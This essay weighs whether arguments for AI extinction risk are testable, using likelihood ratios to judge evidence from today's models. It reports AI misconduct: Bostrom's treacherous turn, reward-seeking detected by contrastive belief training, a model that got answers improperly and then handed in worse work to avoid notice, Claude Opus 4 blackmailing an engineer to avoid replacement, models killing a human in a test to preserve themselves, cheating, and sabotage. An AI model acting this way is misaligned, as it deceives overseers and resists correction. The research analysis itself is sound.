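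Collier makes a different complaint in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the magazine Asterisk. Collier also worries about superintelligence and thinks Yudkowsky's old blog posts contain a consistent argument for doom, but finds the book "selectively permeable to evidence". In Collier's view, Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about today's AI when these help their case and rely on pure reason when they don't. For example, they argue that AI will have strange aims because engineers grow it instead of designing it, but Yudkowsky had already reached this conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AI by hand.

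Collier also recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and the level of Einstein, and that it has spent plenty of time there. So Yudkowsky has made at least one prediction about the period before superintelligence, and it was wrong. After reading an earlier version of the review, he said that his argument does not depend on a sudden jump in ability. Collier disagrees, because without a jump there would be several chances to correct mistakes. In Lakatos's terms, they are arguing about whether the jump belonged to the hard core or the belt. If Collier is right, Yudkowsky still holds his conclusion after losing a central premise.

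A third review, Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, published by the legal and security site Lawfare, calls the book's thesis "unproven", a much weaker charge than "unfalsifiable". Kraus thinks that nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. Kraus finds Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story implausible because the AI's makers do no real safety testing and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks, and adds that their claim about humanity responding badly to shocks would need a book of its own. Kraus also considers the skeptics' case unproven, writing that it is "far too early for skeptics to declare victory".

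### Was the clause there before the evidence?

One way to spot an immunizing move is to check when the clause in question was added. If it was in the theory before the contrary evidence appeared, it was not added to save the theory from that evidence.

| Clause | Early statement | Awkward evidence | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed sign will come | Yudkowsky's essay, 2017 | Incidents since 2023 that have not produced agreement | The clause |
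| An AI's aims will change sharply as it becomes superintelligent | Yudkowsky, 2006 | Friendly chatbots, from late 2022 | The clause |
| A weak AI may behave well only until it is strong | Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Friendly chatbots | The clause |
| Chatbots sound friendly because training made them say friendly things | Online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 2025 | Friendly chatbots | The evidence |

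A4 passes this test easily. MetaFilter users were discussing *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* on 15 October 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT's release, so Yudkowsky then had no disappointing evidence about chatbots to explain away.

The dates are less favourable to advocates in the case of friendly chatbots, because their current explanation came after the chatbots did. Advocates had long said that good behaviour in a weak AI would prove little, but they had expected the AI to be biding its time or to change later. In 2025 their explanation is that companies trained the chatbots to talk this way. Companies certainly do this, and the explanation may well be true.

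Passing the test is not enough, because conspiracy theorists also have their excuses ready from the start. Boudry suggests also checking whether believers have an independent reason to expect the evidence to be missing. Astronomers once explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, Vulcan, just as they had explained oddities in Uranus's orbit by Neptune. They soon gave up on Vulcan, mainly because nobody could say why telescopes kept missing it. Yudkowsky has independent reasons for A4 in the poor record of inventors and forecasters, even if some of his anecdotes are weak. The explanation of friendly chatbots also has some merit, because it implies that they should behave worse in situations unlike their training, which researchers can check.

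Another warning sign is a defender who moves between two versions of a claim. Boudry and Braeckman illustrate this with an image from the philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in which a medieval lord lives on pleasant open land, the bailey, and retreats to a stone tower, the motte, when enemies come. A campaigner who tells ministers that there will be no sign, then retreats to "no agreed sign" when challenged, does the same. This evades criticism, but it doesn't weaken the more careful claim.

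### Counting evidence in both directions

R3 accuses advocates of discounting an AI's good behaviour and counting its bad behaviour as confirmation. This resembles the astrologer Boudry describes, who mentions the moment of conception only when a forecast based on the date of birth has failed. But treating good and bad behaviour differently can be reasonable. We learn little about a shop assistant's feelings from a smile, because smiling is part of the job, but we learn a good deal if the assistant swears at customers.

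The proper measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose somebody thinks a theory is 50% likely, and that a test would reveal hostility 20% of the time if the theory is true and 4% of the time if it is false. Hostility then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the estimate to 83%. A clean result has a ratio of 0.8/0.96, or 0.83, and lowers the estimate to 45%. The clean result changes the estimate less, but it has to lower it if hostility would raise it. Ten clean results from independent tests would lower the estimate to about 14%, though tests of systems with similar training are not really independent, so the true fall would be smaller.

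So an advocate whose estimate rises when AI misbehaves must be willing to lower it, at least slightly, when AI behaves well. A reader who agreed with Barnett's comment argued that if MIRI's staff grew more confident of doom because of what they saw, then some other observation would have made them less confident, and their theory was falsifiable all along. The reader complained that people sympathetic to MIRI tend to deny this. If they accepted it, they would have to say what that other observation would have been.

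The ratio also depends on which rival the advocates are arguing with. Yudkowsky made a risky prediction when he disagreed with people who thought AGI was too far off to matter, and the forecasts have since moved in his favour. But Barnett and colleagues also expect very capable AI, so its arrival would not favour either side. A forum reader raised a similar objection to the suggestion that MIRI deserves credit for predicting that AI would cheat at its tasks. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for steering away, and it learned to ride in circles. People in the field therefore knew about the problem before Yudkowsky founded MIRI's predecessor in 2000.

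Critics also complain that the advocates will not bet. One critic said that an attempt to arrange a bet with Soares "went nowhere" and that Christiano had done barely better with Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, quoted this statement and disputed it. Christiano and Yudkowsky did eventually give odds on whether AI would win gold at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI won gold, which favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of about 2, but this is evidence about the speed of progress, not about whether superintelligence kills people.

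Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so they have to be paid up front. Under Barnett and colleagues' essay on the forum, one reader proposed taking $1,000 in 2026 and paying back $2,000, adjusted for interest, in 2035. The prospective lender was interested but saw about a 25% chance of never getting the money back for reasons unrelated to AI, so the odds in such a bet partly depend on how much two strangers trust each other.

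### Can someone know the end without knowing the way there?

When critics demand earlier predictions, Yudkowsky replies that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict than the steps before them. Barnett calls this a cop-out, because people can usually forecast next month better than next century.

Yudkowsky is right that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting exactly how or when it will happen. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is 1/2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. A beginner playing the chess program Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can be sure of losing. Barnett accepts that such cases exist. Chemists, he says, can predict the end of a reaction because they have strong evidence about where reactions settle. But he finds the chess comparison too vague to be useful. It assumes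 that humanity and AGI are two players in a game that only one can win, that the AGI wants to win, and that winning means killing everyone.

The forecasts in these examples also rest on many past observations, which the AI case lacks. We trust the forecast about the atom because physicists have watched huge numbers of atoms decay, and the forecast about Stockfish because it has beaten so many people. Tests elsewhere can give us reason to believe a theory about an endpoint. Somebody who predicts that nuclear war would kill billions can explain how one bomb kills a hundred thousand, and an astronomer who predicts an asteroid strike can say where to point a telescope tonight. It is reasonable to ask MIRI for a few predictions that its theory implies and its rivals' theories don't, though not for predictions of everything about the next few years.

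### The same charge against those who would wait

A claim can be hard to test and still be true. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the others over a year. Astronomers looked for this shift after Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but their instruments weren't good enough to detect it until 1838. They were right to believe him before 1838, but by then they had plenty of other evidence. The difficulty of testing a theory is a reason not to reject it early, but it doesn't justify being 90% sure of it.

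The prediction of extinction is especially hard to test, because if it came true nobody would be left to learn from the result. Its advocates cannot be blamed for that, but they have to rely on weaker evidence from testing parts of the theory, such as whether training gives AI systems aims that their makers did not intend.

The claim that superintelligence will be safe is no easier to test. If nothing we can observe beforehand bears on whether it will be lethal, then nothing bears on whether it will be safe either, so "unfalsifiable" cannot be a reason to believe one claim and not the other. Barnett and colleagues rely on R4, the claim that people will find and fix AI's faults step by step. They point out that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company noticed problems and patched them. This is evidence about those models, but none of them could overthrow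 a government. Whether the method would work on a model that could is still an open question, and it is the point of the dispute over having only "one try".

R4 is still somewhat easier to test than A1. It implies that each new generation of AI will be fixable, so a fault that engineers repeatedly failed to remove would count against it. But its defenders can also shield it from counterevidence by describing every failure short of disaster as one of the problems they expected to observe and correct. To prevent this, they would have to say in advance how long a fault may last, or how much harm it may do, before they admit that patching isn't working.

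People who ask governments to wait for evidence seldom go that far. Barnett and colleagues come closer than most by implying that catching AI systems plotting to kill people would matter. But they do not say how many such cases it would take, how capable the systems would have to be, or whether a plot in a laboratory test would count. Others make the charge without setting a standard that their own side could meet. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, makes it against Bostrom's book. One reader replied that the book is unfalsifiable only in the weak sense that almost every book is, because few authors make bold predictions about the near future.

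Gwern's complaint about people who promise to act after a warning shot, without saying what one would look like, also applies to ministers. A minister who promises to consider a halt "when the evidence is clearer" can repeat the promise after every incident without contradicting themselves. Like the advocates' theory, this policy might be wrong for years before anything exposed it, and if A2 is true, the first event to expose it would leave no chance to change course.

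## What the behaviour of today's AI can show about later AI

Most of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting no agreed sign are about people. Advocates also give a technical reason, which would apply even if every observer were well informed and willing to speak up. An AI with dangerous aims might behave well while it was weak, so observers would see nothing alarming.

### The treacherous turn

The best-known version of this idea is in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines a future in which a driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from good data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. A team then tests a far more general AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off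 computing environment where it can do no damage. It behaves well, and its behaviour improves as the team makes it more intelligent, so they release it and it destroys humanity.

The measurements in the story are correct, and the trend towards safety is real. But the trend reverses once the AI is strong enough, because cooperating is the best policy for an AI that people can still switch off, whatever its goals. Bostrom calls this reversal the treacherous turn. A deliberate treacherous turn requires an AI with goals its makers would reject, enough understanding to see that revealing them would get it corrected, and enough skill to hide them during testing.

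Bostrom warns against picturing only an AI that behaves well to survive until it is strong enough to turn on people. An AI that did not care about its own survival might malfunction on purpose, in an interesting or reassuring way, so that engineers who studied it would trust the next system more. An AI could also turn without having deceived anyone beforehand. Suppose engineers give an AI the goal of making the project's sponsor happy. For a long time, the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then the AI becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then it has nothing to hide, so even a perfect lie detector would clear it. People who object that today's chatbots are obviously not biding their time have an answer to the worry about a plotting AI, but not to the worry that an honest AI could change as it becomes more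 capable.

### One try

Yudkowsky and Soares instead distinguish the time before an AI can kill everyone and resist correction from the time after, and they call crossing that gap the central difficulty of alignment. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try. This argument assumes even less than Bostrom's, because the AI only has to face a choice that it never had during testing, without plotting or even changing.

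Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no sharp line between AI that people can switch off and AI that could take over the world. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off but could not take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar stage. They also imagine people using genetic engineering to make each generation smarter than the last. The final generation could easily defeat everyone else, but they think it would be odd to say that we had only one try at making the project safe, because we could watch the earlier generations and adjust.

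A long middle period would produce more evidence, but there would still be a first occasion on which an AI could win outright, so the question is whether conduct in the middle period predicts conduct on that occasion. The Microsoft example is less reassuring than Barnett and colleagues suppose. Microsoft obeys court orders partly because it would lose a fight with the state, so its obedience is little evidence of what it would do if it couldn't lose. We are relaxed about Microsoft mainly because people run it, and we know a good deal about people. The genetic engineering example works for the same reason, since cleverer humans would presumably keep most human instincts. The dispute is over whether AI trained on human writing gives us similar grounds for confidence.

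### Why good behaviour has to count for something

Neither argument justifies ignoring good behaviour. Yudkowsky explained why in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), ten years before the fire alarm essay. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described in 1631 how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took an evil life as proof of guilt, but also a good life, because witches try to appear virtuous. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof of guilt.

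The accusers were breaking a law of probability. Let H be a hypothesis and E something we might observe. Either H is true and we see E, or H is true and we don't, so the two cases together make up the whole probability of H:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H after seeing E. The left side is our current belief in H. The right side is the average of what we might believe after looking, weighted by how likely each result is. The two must be equal, so if seeing E would raise our belief in H, not seeing E must lower it. This is a standard result in statistics, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites a 1983 paper by Goldstein for it.

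Good and bad behaviour in a test need not change someone's estimate of the danger by the same amount. Suppose somebody thinks it 50% likely that the danger is real, meaning that AI built with today's methods will turn on us once it is strong enough. Suppose also that a present-day AI behaves well in a given test with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.99 if it is not.

| Result of the test | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Overall chance | Belief afterwards |
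|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.945 | 0.476 |
| Bad behaviour | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.909 |

Good behaviour lowers the belief only from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.945 = 0.476, while bad behaviour raises it to 0.05 / 0.055 = 0.909. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average is 0.945 × 0.476 + 0.055 × 0.909 = 0.5, as the rule requires.

The small reductions add up. Each good result multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9 / 0.99, or 1/1.1. Twenty independent good results divide the odds by 1.1²⁰, about 6.7, which lowers a 50% belief in danger to about 13%. Someone who started at 90%, close to the estimate of MIRI's research leaders, would be at 57% after twenty good results and below 10% after 47. One bad result multiplies the odds by ten, which cancels about 24 good ones.

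The position would be immune to evidence if bad behaviour raised the belief and good behaviour never lowered it. With the numbers above, somebody who went to 0.909 after bad behaviour but stayed at 0.5 after good behaviour would have an average future belief of 0.5225. They would expect any test to leave them more worried on average, so they should be more worried already. In practice, they have made the position immune by deciding how to treat the evidence before seeing it.

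An advocate can consistently say that today's AI is too unlike a superintelligence for its behaviour to be evidence either way. The advocate can then discount good behaviour by today's AI, but must also stop citing blackmail by it as evidence.

### How many observations are there?

The fall from 0.5 to 0.13 assumes that the twenty results are independent, so that whether we suppose the danger is real or unreal, knowing one result does not help us guess the next. The possibility of a treacherous turn is a reason to doubt this.

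Suppose that if the danger is real, there is an 80% chance that the AI is quiet, meaning that it behaves exactly like a safe one until it is strong. A quiet AI therefore passes each test with probability 0.99. In the remaining 20% of cases the dangerous AI is careless and passes only 54% of the time. The chance that a dangerous AI passes one test is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.9, the same as before, and one good result again lowers the belief in danger to 0.476. After twenty good results, however, the belief is still 0.444, and more good results would leave it there, because the tests have ruled out the careless AI but cannot distinguish the quiet one from a safe one.

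Most of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far observations of today's AI count as independent evidence. Barnett and colleagues point to the millions of people who talk to AI every day, in situations unlike anything in its training, and almost never catch it plotting. If those conversations were even slightly independent, they would have settled the matter long ago. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect treat them as a handful of observations. They have a point, since a million conversations with one chatbot all involve the same network, and all of them took place while the AI was too weak to take over. But some observations do differ in important ways. Companies use different data and training methods, and newer models have more freedom to act than older ones, so good behaviour from all of them is better evidence than the same amount of good behaviour from one.

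After a long good record, only the quiet AI and the safe one are left in the example. Both slip up 1% of the time, so a slip no longer helps us tell which one we have, and the belief stays at 0.444. Advocates who explain away years of good behaviour by saying that a dangerous AI would behave well should therefore not change their view much because of ordinary misbehaviour afterwards. They can still change it if the AI does something a safe AI would hardly ever do, such as covering its tracks.

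The legal scholar John Danaher noticed the problem in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), which compares Bostrom's treacherous turn to a defence of belief in God. Critics of that belief argue that some suffering looks pointless and that a good and all-powerful God would not allow it. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to tell whether it really is pointless. On Bostrom's argument, people likewise cannot conclude from an AI's friendly behaviour that it is friendly, because a cleverer mind may be hiding its real aims. Danaher is sympathetic to worries about AI and says he wants to debug the argument, not to mock it.

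Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument leads in one of two directions. If an AI can hide its abilities as well as its aims, then a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson might already be waiting for its chance. Danaher suggests that this is absurd, and that it resembles David Hume's point that past sunrises never prove the sun will rise tomorrow. Nobody lives by Hume's point, so perhaps we should go on trusting careful tests. The other possibility is that the argument is right, in which case Bostrom is not worried enough, because we ought to shut down all AI research at once and hope it isn't too late.

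The example shows a middle position, in which suspicion of an AI's good behaviour depends on how likely that AI is to be fooling its testers. A system that cannot form any idea of its testers cannot set out to fool them. For Watson the likelihood is close to zero, so its good behaviour counts almost in full as evidence. The likelihood is higher for an AI that can recognise a test. Suspicion should therefore grow with ability, which means that good behaviour gives less reassurance as models improve, but this is not a reason to distrust every AI.

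Bostrom allows for a moment when an AI has first thought of deceiving people but has not yet hidden that thought, though he fears the moment would be brief. But if many AI systems pass through a stage of hiding things clumsily, testers should catch some of them, so the theory makes a prediction about systems weaker than a superintelligence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was hiding a cheat, not a plan to take over the world. Still, a safe AI would rarely do this, and a model slightly better at it would not have been caught.

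### Six cases and a plate of cookies

Yudkowsky and Soares do use evidence from existing AI. The online supplement to their book lists six troubling cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, wrote computer worms and left itself messages. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic created, several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. xAI's chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT flattered users excessively after an update. Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

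They write that these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and unlike what one would expect if it were easy to make AI nice. The balance rule permits this comparison. Cheating and blackmail are more probable if alignment is hard than if it is easy, so the cases should raise our estimate of the probability that it is hard.

The list doesn't count the occasions on which nothing bad happened. With the numbers in the worked example, six independent bad results would multiply the odds of danger by a million, and about 145 independent good results would cancel them. Anyone who collects only the bad results will always end up alarmed. Yudkowsky and Soares do address the good ones. They call chatbots "noisy sources of evidence", since training taught them to sound friendly, and say that a claim to be friendly is "just not very much evidence". This is consistent with the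 rule as long as they treat such a claim as at least some evidence.

Their other reason is that most of the goals behind friendly behaviour would turn out badly in a stronger AI. This reason is weaker, because counting possible goals does not tell us how likely training is to produce each one. Most ways of combining flour, eggs and sugar don't make a cake, yet bakers reliably make cakes. Yudkowsky and Soares need an argument that training produces goals more or less at random, and the friendliness of chatbots is slight evidence that it doesn't.

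Bad behaviour is noisy evidence too, because a model that learned from the internet to imitate a helpful assistant also learned to imitate villains. Anthropic now thinks that the blackmail came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report in which the UK's AI Security Institute complained that many tests for scheming rely on anecdotes and lack control conditions. If friendly talk is weak evidence because companies trained for it, so is a villainous speech that a made-up story invited.

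Barnett and colleagues make the opposite mistake. They count the absence of murderous plots as evidence against the theory, so by the same rule they must count some misconduct as evidence for it. But they write that none of the six cases supports it, because all the behaviour is "distinctly human, not alien". The behaviour has human precedents, since Hitler was a real person and wildly antisemitic, and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail.

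Humans have done almost every bad thing imaginable, including mass murder. If "a human might do that" is enough to dismiss a case, then even an AI caught planning a massacre would count as human-like, and no misconduct could ever be evidence that AI is alien. Whether AI is human-like or alien also probably matters little for safety. S.K., who went through the Mechanize essay line by line on the forum LessWrong, replied that if AI has human drives, aligning it might be no easier than stopping Germans from embracing Nazism. Barnett and colleagues argue that people who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to them. Whether this follows depends on which humans the AI resembles, how many copies there are, and whether anyone could stop them.

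S.K. notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit, and that Claude models have shown a similar fascination. It is hard to think of a human motive for such strange behaviour, which makes it better evidence for alien drives than blackmail is. But it seems harmless, and it does little to show that an AI would kill people to pursue such an interest.

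The two sides also disagree about what odd inputs show. Yudkowsky and Soares note that chatbots act strangely when given jailbreaks, which are messages designed to get round their restrictions, and take this as a hint of how AI might behave in surroundings unlike its training. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody will choose a superintelligence's surroundings in order to trip it up. This is a fair point about jailbreaks, but it does not apply to Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, which nobody was trying to cause. As S.K. notes, an xAI employee had written an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could support.

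We eat a coworker's home-made cookies because long experience has taught us that coworkers are safe. That experience is strong evidence because some of those coworkers could have poisoned us and got away with it, and they didn't. No AI has yet had a comparable chance to overthrow a government, so the good behaviour of today's AI is weaker evidence about later AI.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

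Researchers can go beyond counting good and bad conduct and try to find out *why* a model behaves well. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at the testing organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI published the most direct attempt so far.

Companies train AI partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The companies hope that the model learns to do what they intend, but it might instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call such a model a reward-seeker. It is a milder version of the quiet AI in the example above. As long as the grader rewards what the companies intend, a reward-seeker does exactly what a well-intentioned model would do, so observing its behaviour cannot show which kind of model it is.

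To test whether a model cared about users or sought reward, the researchers changed its beliefs about what users and its grader like. They wrote thousands of fake documents, including memos, news articles and textbook pages, and trained two copies of the model on opposite versions. One copy learned, for instance, that the grader likes double quotation marks in computer code and users like single ones, while the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and checked whose preference they followed. A model that cares about users should follow the users' supposed preference, and a reward-seeker should follow the grader's.

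Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would not have worked, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. Early trials that gave only the grader's preference, without an opposing one, also failed. Models reasoned that if one authority liked something, the others probably did too, so a change in behaviour did not show whom they were trying to please.

The team first tested the method on three models with known loyalties, having trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified all three correctly. On three other sets of tasks, it rated the user-pleasing model as leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that model's training, partly because the original model already leaned that way. They may be right, but the result still counts slightly against the method.

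They then tested four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken before any safety training. They made 36 retrained copies of each snapshot and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Over the course of training, the models sided more and more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Little changed in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the evidence was mixed on the other two, which the researchers cannot explain.

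Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it cannot finish its task without the tool.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
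| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Each figure comes from about 300 trials. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify official reports, showed the same pattern.

The right-hand column shows that when the model expected a reward for honesty, promise-breaking fell from 24% to 9% as training went on. A tester who saw only those results would have wrongly concluded that more training makes AI more honest, much like the people in Bostrom's story who came to believe that smarter AI is safer. The left-hand column shows that over the same period the model became far more willing to break its word when it expected a reward for doing so.

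If a model expects a reward for honesty in two tests, passing both does not count as two independent results. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* notes that visible misbehaviour is declining in leading models, and asks whether they are becoming aligned or just better at doing what they think their grader rewards. On this evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares were right to discount good test scores, and even a long run of them shouldn't get full credit as a sign that a model is trustworthy.

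But the result also weakens the claim that we can never learn about motives from behaviour. Højmark and colleagues built a test that separates two kinds of model that we cannot tell apart by ordinary observation, and it could have come out the other way. If the late snapshot had kept its promises whatever it believed about the grader, people who expect training to produce the wrong aims should have become less confident.

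The experiment also does not show a treacherous turn, since nothing in it suggests that o3 had long-term plans. A reward-seeker may value approval for its own sake, or may want it only to protect some other aim until it no longer needs to please anyone, and the method cannot distinguish these cases. Bostrom's sponsor-pleasing AI is a closer match than his plotting one, since it too does exactly what its makers want until a better way of scoring appears. The company did not sell these snapshots. Safety training may remove the tendency to seek reward, or it may mainly teach the model what graders want in safety tests, which would make the problem harder to see.

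The method seems to pick up real differences in models' character. Redwood Research, another safety group, had separately trained two models to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version Redwood had trained to cheat. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and only 15 in the version trained to cheat. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, this fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

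### The blackmail that stopped

The best recent evidence on the other side concerns the first of the six cases. In the original test, Claude Opus 4 read invented emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's later finding that, in tests of 16 models, those from every developer did something similar at least some of the time.

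In May 2026 Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that the company had fixed this. Opus 4 had blackmailed people in up to 96% of trials in some versions of the test, but Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in none. The researchers settled on training examples quite unlike the test, in which a *user* could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, rather than simply drilling the model on blackmail scenarios (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). This training carried over to cases where the AI itself could reach a goal in these ways, and Anthropic also saw improvements in other kinds of behaviour.

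Barnett and colleagues predict this pattern in R4, where people notice a fault and then remove it. Under the balance rule, treaty advocates must lower their estimates of the danger in response, though perhaps not by much. Suppose that engineers would manage such a fix with probability 0.9 if alignment is manageable and 0.7 if it isn't, since training against visible faults should often work either way. An advocate who began at 50% on danger would then drop to 44% after a success and rise to 75% after a failure. Advocates who would have counted a failure as strong evidence of danger must therefore count the success as at least weak evidence against it.

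How much the success should count depends again on whether the new models are honest or good at spotting tests. Anthropic had published the blackmail scenario a year earlier, and a reward-seeking model that recognised it would also get a perfect score. The unusual training examples make this explanation less likely, because a model would not have memorised from them how to respond to an engineer's affair. But it could still have learned more generally that behaviour like blackmail scores badly.

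*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in leading models working on their own: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling material and coaching whistleblowers. Defenders of R4 can say that the process is meant to find such failures. Advocates can say that engineers are still being surprised by systems far weaker than the one they will have to get right first time. Both are true, so to tell which side the new cases favour, we need to know whether such failures are becoming rarer among models with equal freedom to act.

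Better tests would help, and some researchers are making them more realistic. *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies* presents two ways of checking whether Google's Gemini models would sabotage their own safeguards. One places traps inside real internal research code, where a model has fewer signs that it is being tested. Running more quick automatic measures of scheming is not enough. According to *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, the errors in these measures "do not average out", and people find them only by reading what the model did.

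A more telling experiment would combine the two results from 2026. Researchers could take a Claude model with a perfect score, train it on documents that say its grader rewards blackmail, and run the test again. A reward-seeker should start blackmailing people. So should an AI that was pleasing its grader only to avoid correction, unless it realised the documents were false. If the model still refused, that would be evidence against both explanations of its good behaviour, and stronger evidence than many friendly conversations could provide.

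## The essay's predictions compared with events up to 2026

Experiments on today's models are relevant to A1 and A2, the claims about what a superintelligence would do. A4 is mostly a claim about people, so the evidence on it is what scientists, company heads, voters and politicians have said and done since 2017. Readers can now check several of Yudkowsky's statements in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* against that record.

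### What Yudkowsky predicted

He held some of these statements less firmly than others. Near the end of the essay he tells a story in which many startling research papers appear, sober people begin to say that AGI may be only 15 years off, and other experts still disagree. He then calls this an "implausibly specific scenario" that he made up to be concrete, so it should be kept separate from the forecasts around it when scoring the essay.

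| Statement | How firmly he made it | What could refute it before AGI exists |
|---|---|---|
| No unmistakable sign that everyone knows and agrees on will come before a running AGI | Flatly | One such sign |
| There will never be a time before the end when people can call AGI imminent, and act on it, without fear of looking foolish | Flatly | Such a time |
| Any general panic will rest on terrible reasoning and fix on fairly trivial dangers | With confidence | A well-aimed panic |
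| Near the end, heads of major research groups will still write articles calling fear of extinction foolish | As something he expected | Very little, because nobody knows when the end is near |
| Near the end, sceptics will still object that no AI writes computer science papers or holds a truly sensible conversation | As something he expected | An AI that plainly does both |
| Startling papers will pour out at an increasing pace | As one invented possibility | Nothing, because he did not predict it |

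Yudkowsky also qualified his claim that there would be no fire alarm at all. He wrote that some future event might leave people knowing more about the distance to AGI than they did in 2017, though he could not see how.

### Conversation and papers

The statement about sensible conversation has failed, whatever the date of AGI turns out to be. People have been holding sensible conversations with AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a sceptic who says in the last years before AGI that no AI can do this will be wrong. Yudkowsky's word "truly" leaves only a little room for argument.

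He made a related mistake about what such a conversation would mean. He wrote that some scientists would accept that AGI was close only when an AI seemed pretty smart in conversation, and he thought that by then the AI would already be an AGI. After ChatGPT came out, a reader asked in the comments whether it was an AGI or whether the reader's impression of it was wrong. Neither seems to be true, since ChatGPT talked well but could not do most of the intellectual work that people do. The period between an AI that talks well and an AGI has already lasted four years, and during it people have had something impressive to point to.

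Sceptics can also no longer say that AI does not write research papers. In July 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results by an internal model, each solving a long-standing open problem or making substantial progress on one. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts at once, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). These papers are in mathematics and Yudkowsky wrote "computer science", but the difference would not help a sceptic's case.

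The story he called implausibly specific has therefore come closest to what happened. In it he also predicted that experts would keep disagreeing even in the middle of such a flood, and they did, as the gap between Patel's dates and Erdil's shows.

### What the heads of the laboratories said

Yudkowsky expected prestigious heads of AI groups to keep publishing articles calling it foolish to worry about extinction. He thought they would tell readers to focus instead on respectable problems, such as loan-approval software that absorbs human biases.

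In May 2023 the most prominent of them did the opposite. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it two months after the open letter that asked for a six-month pause.

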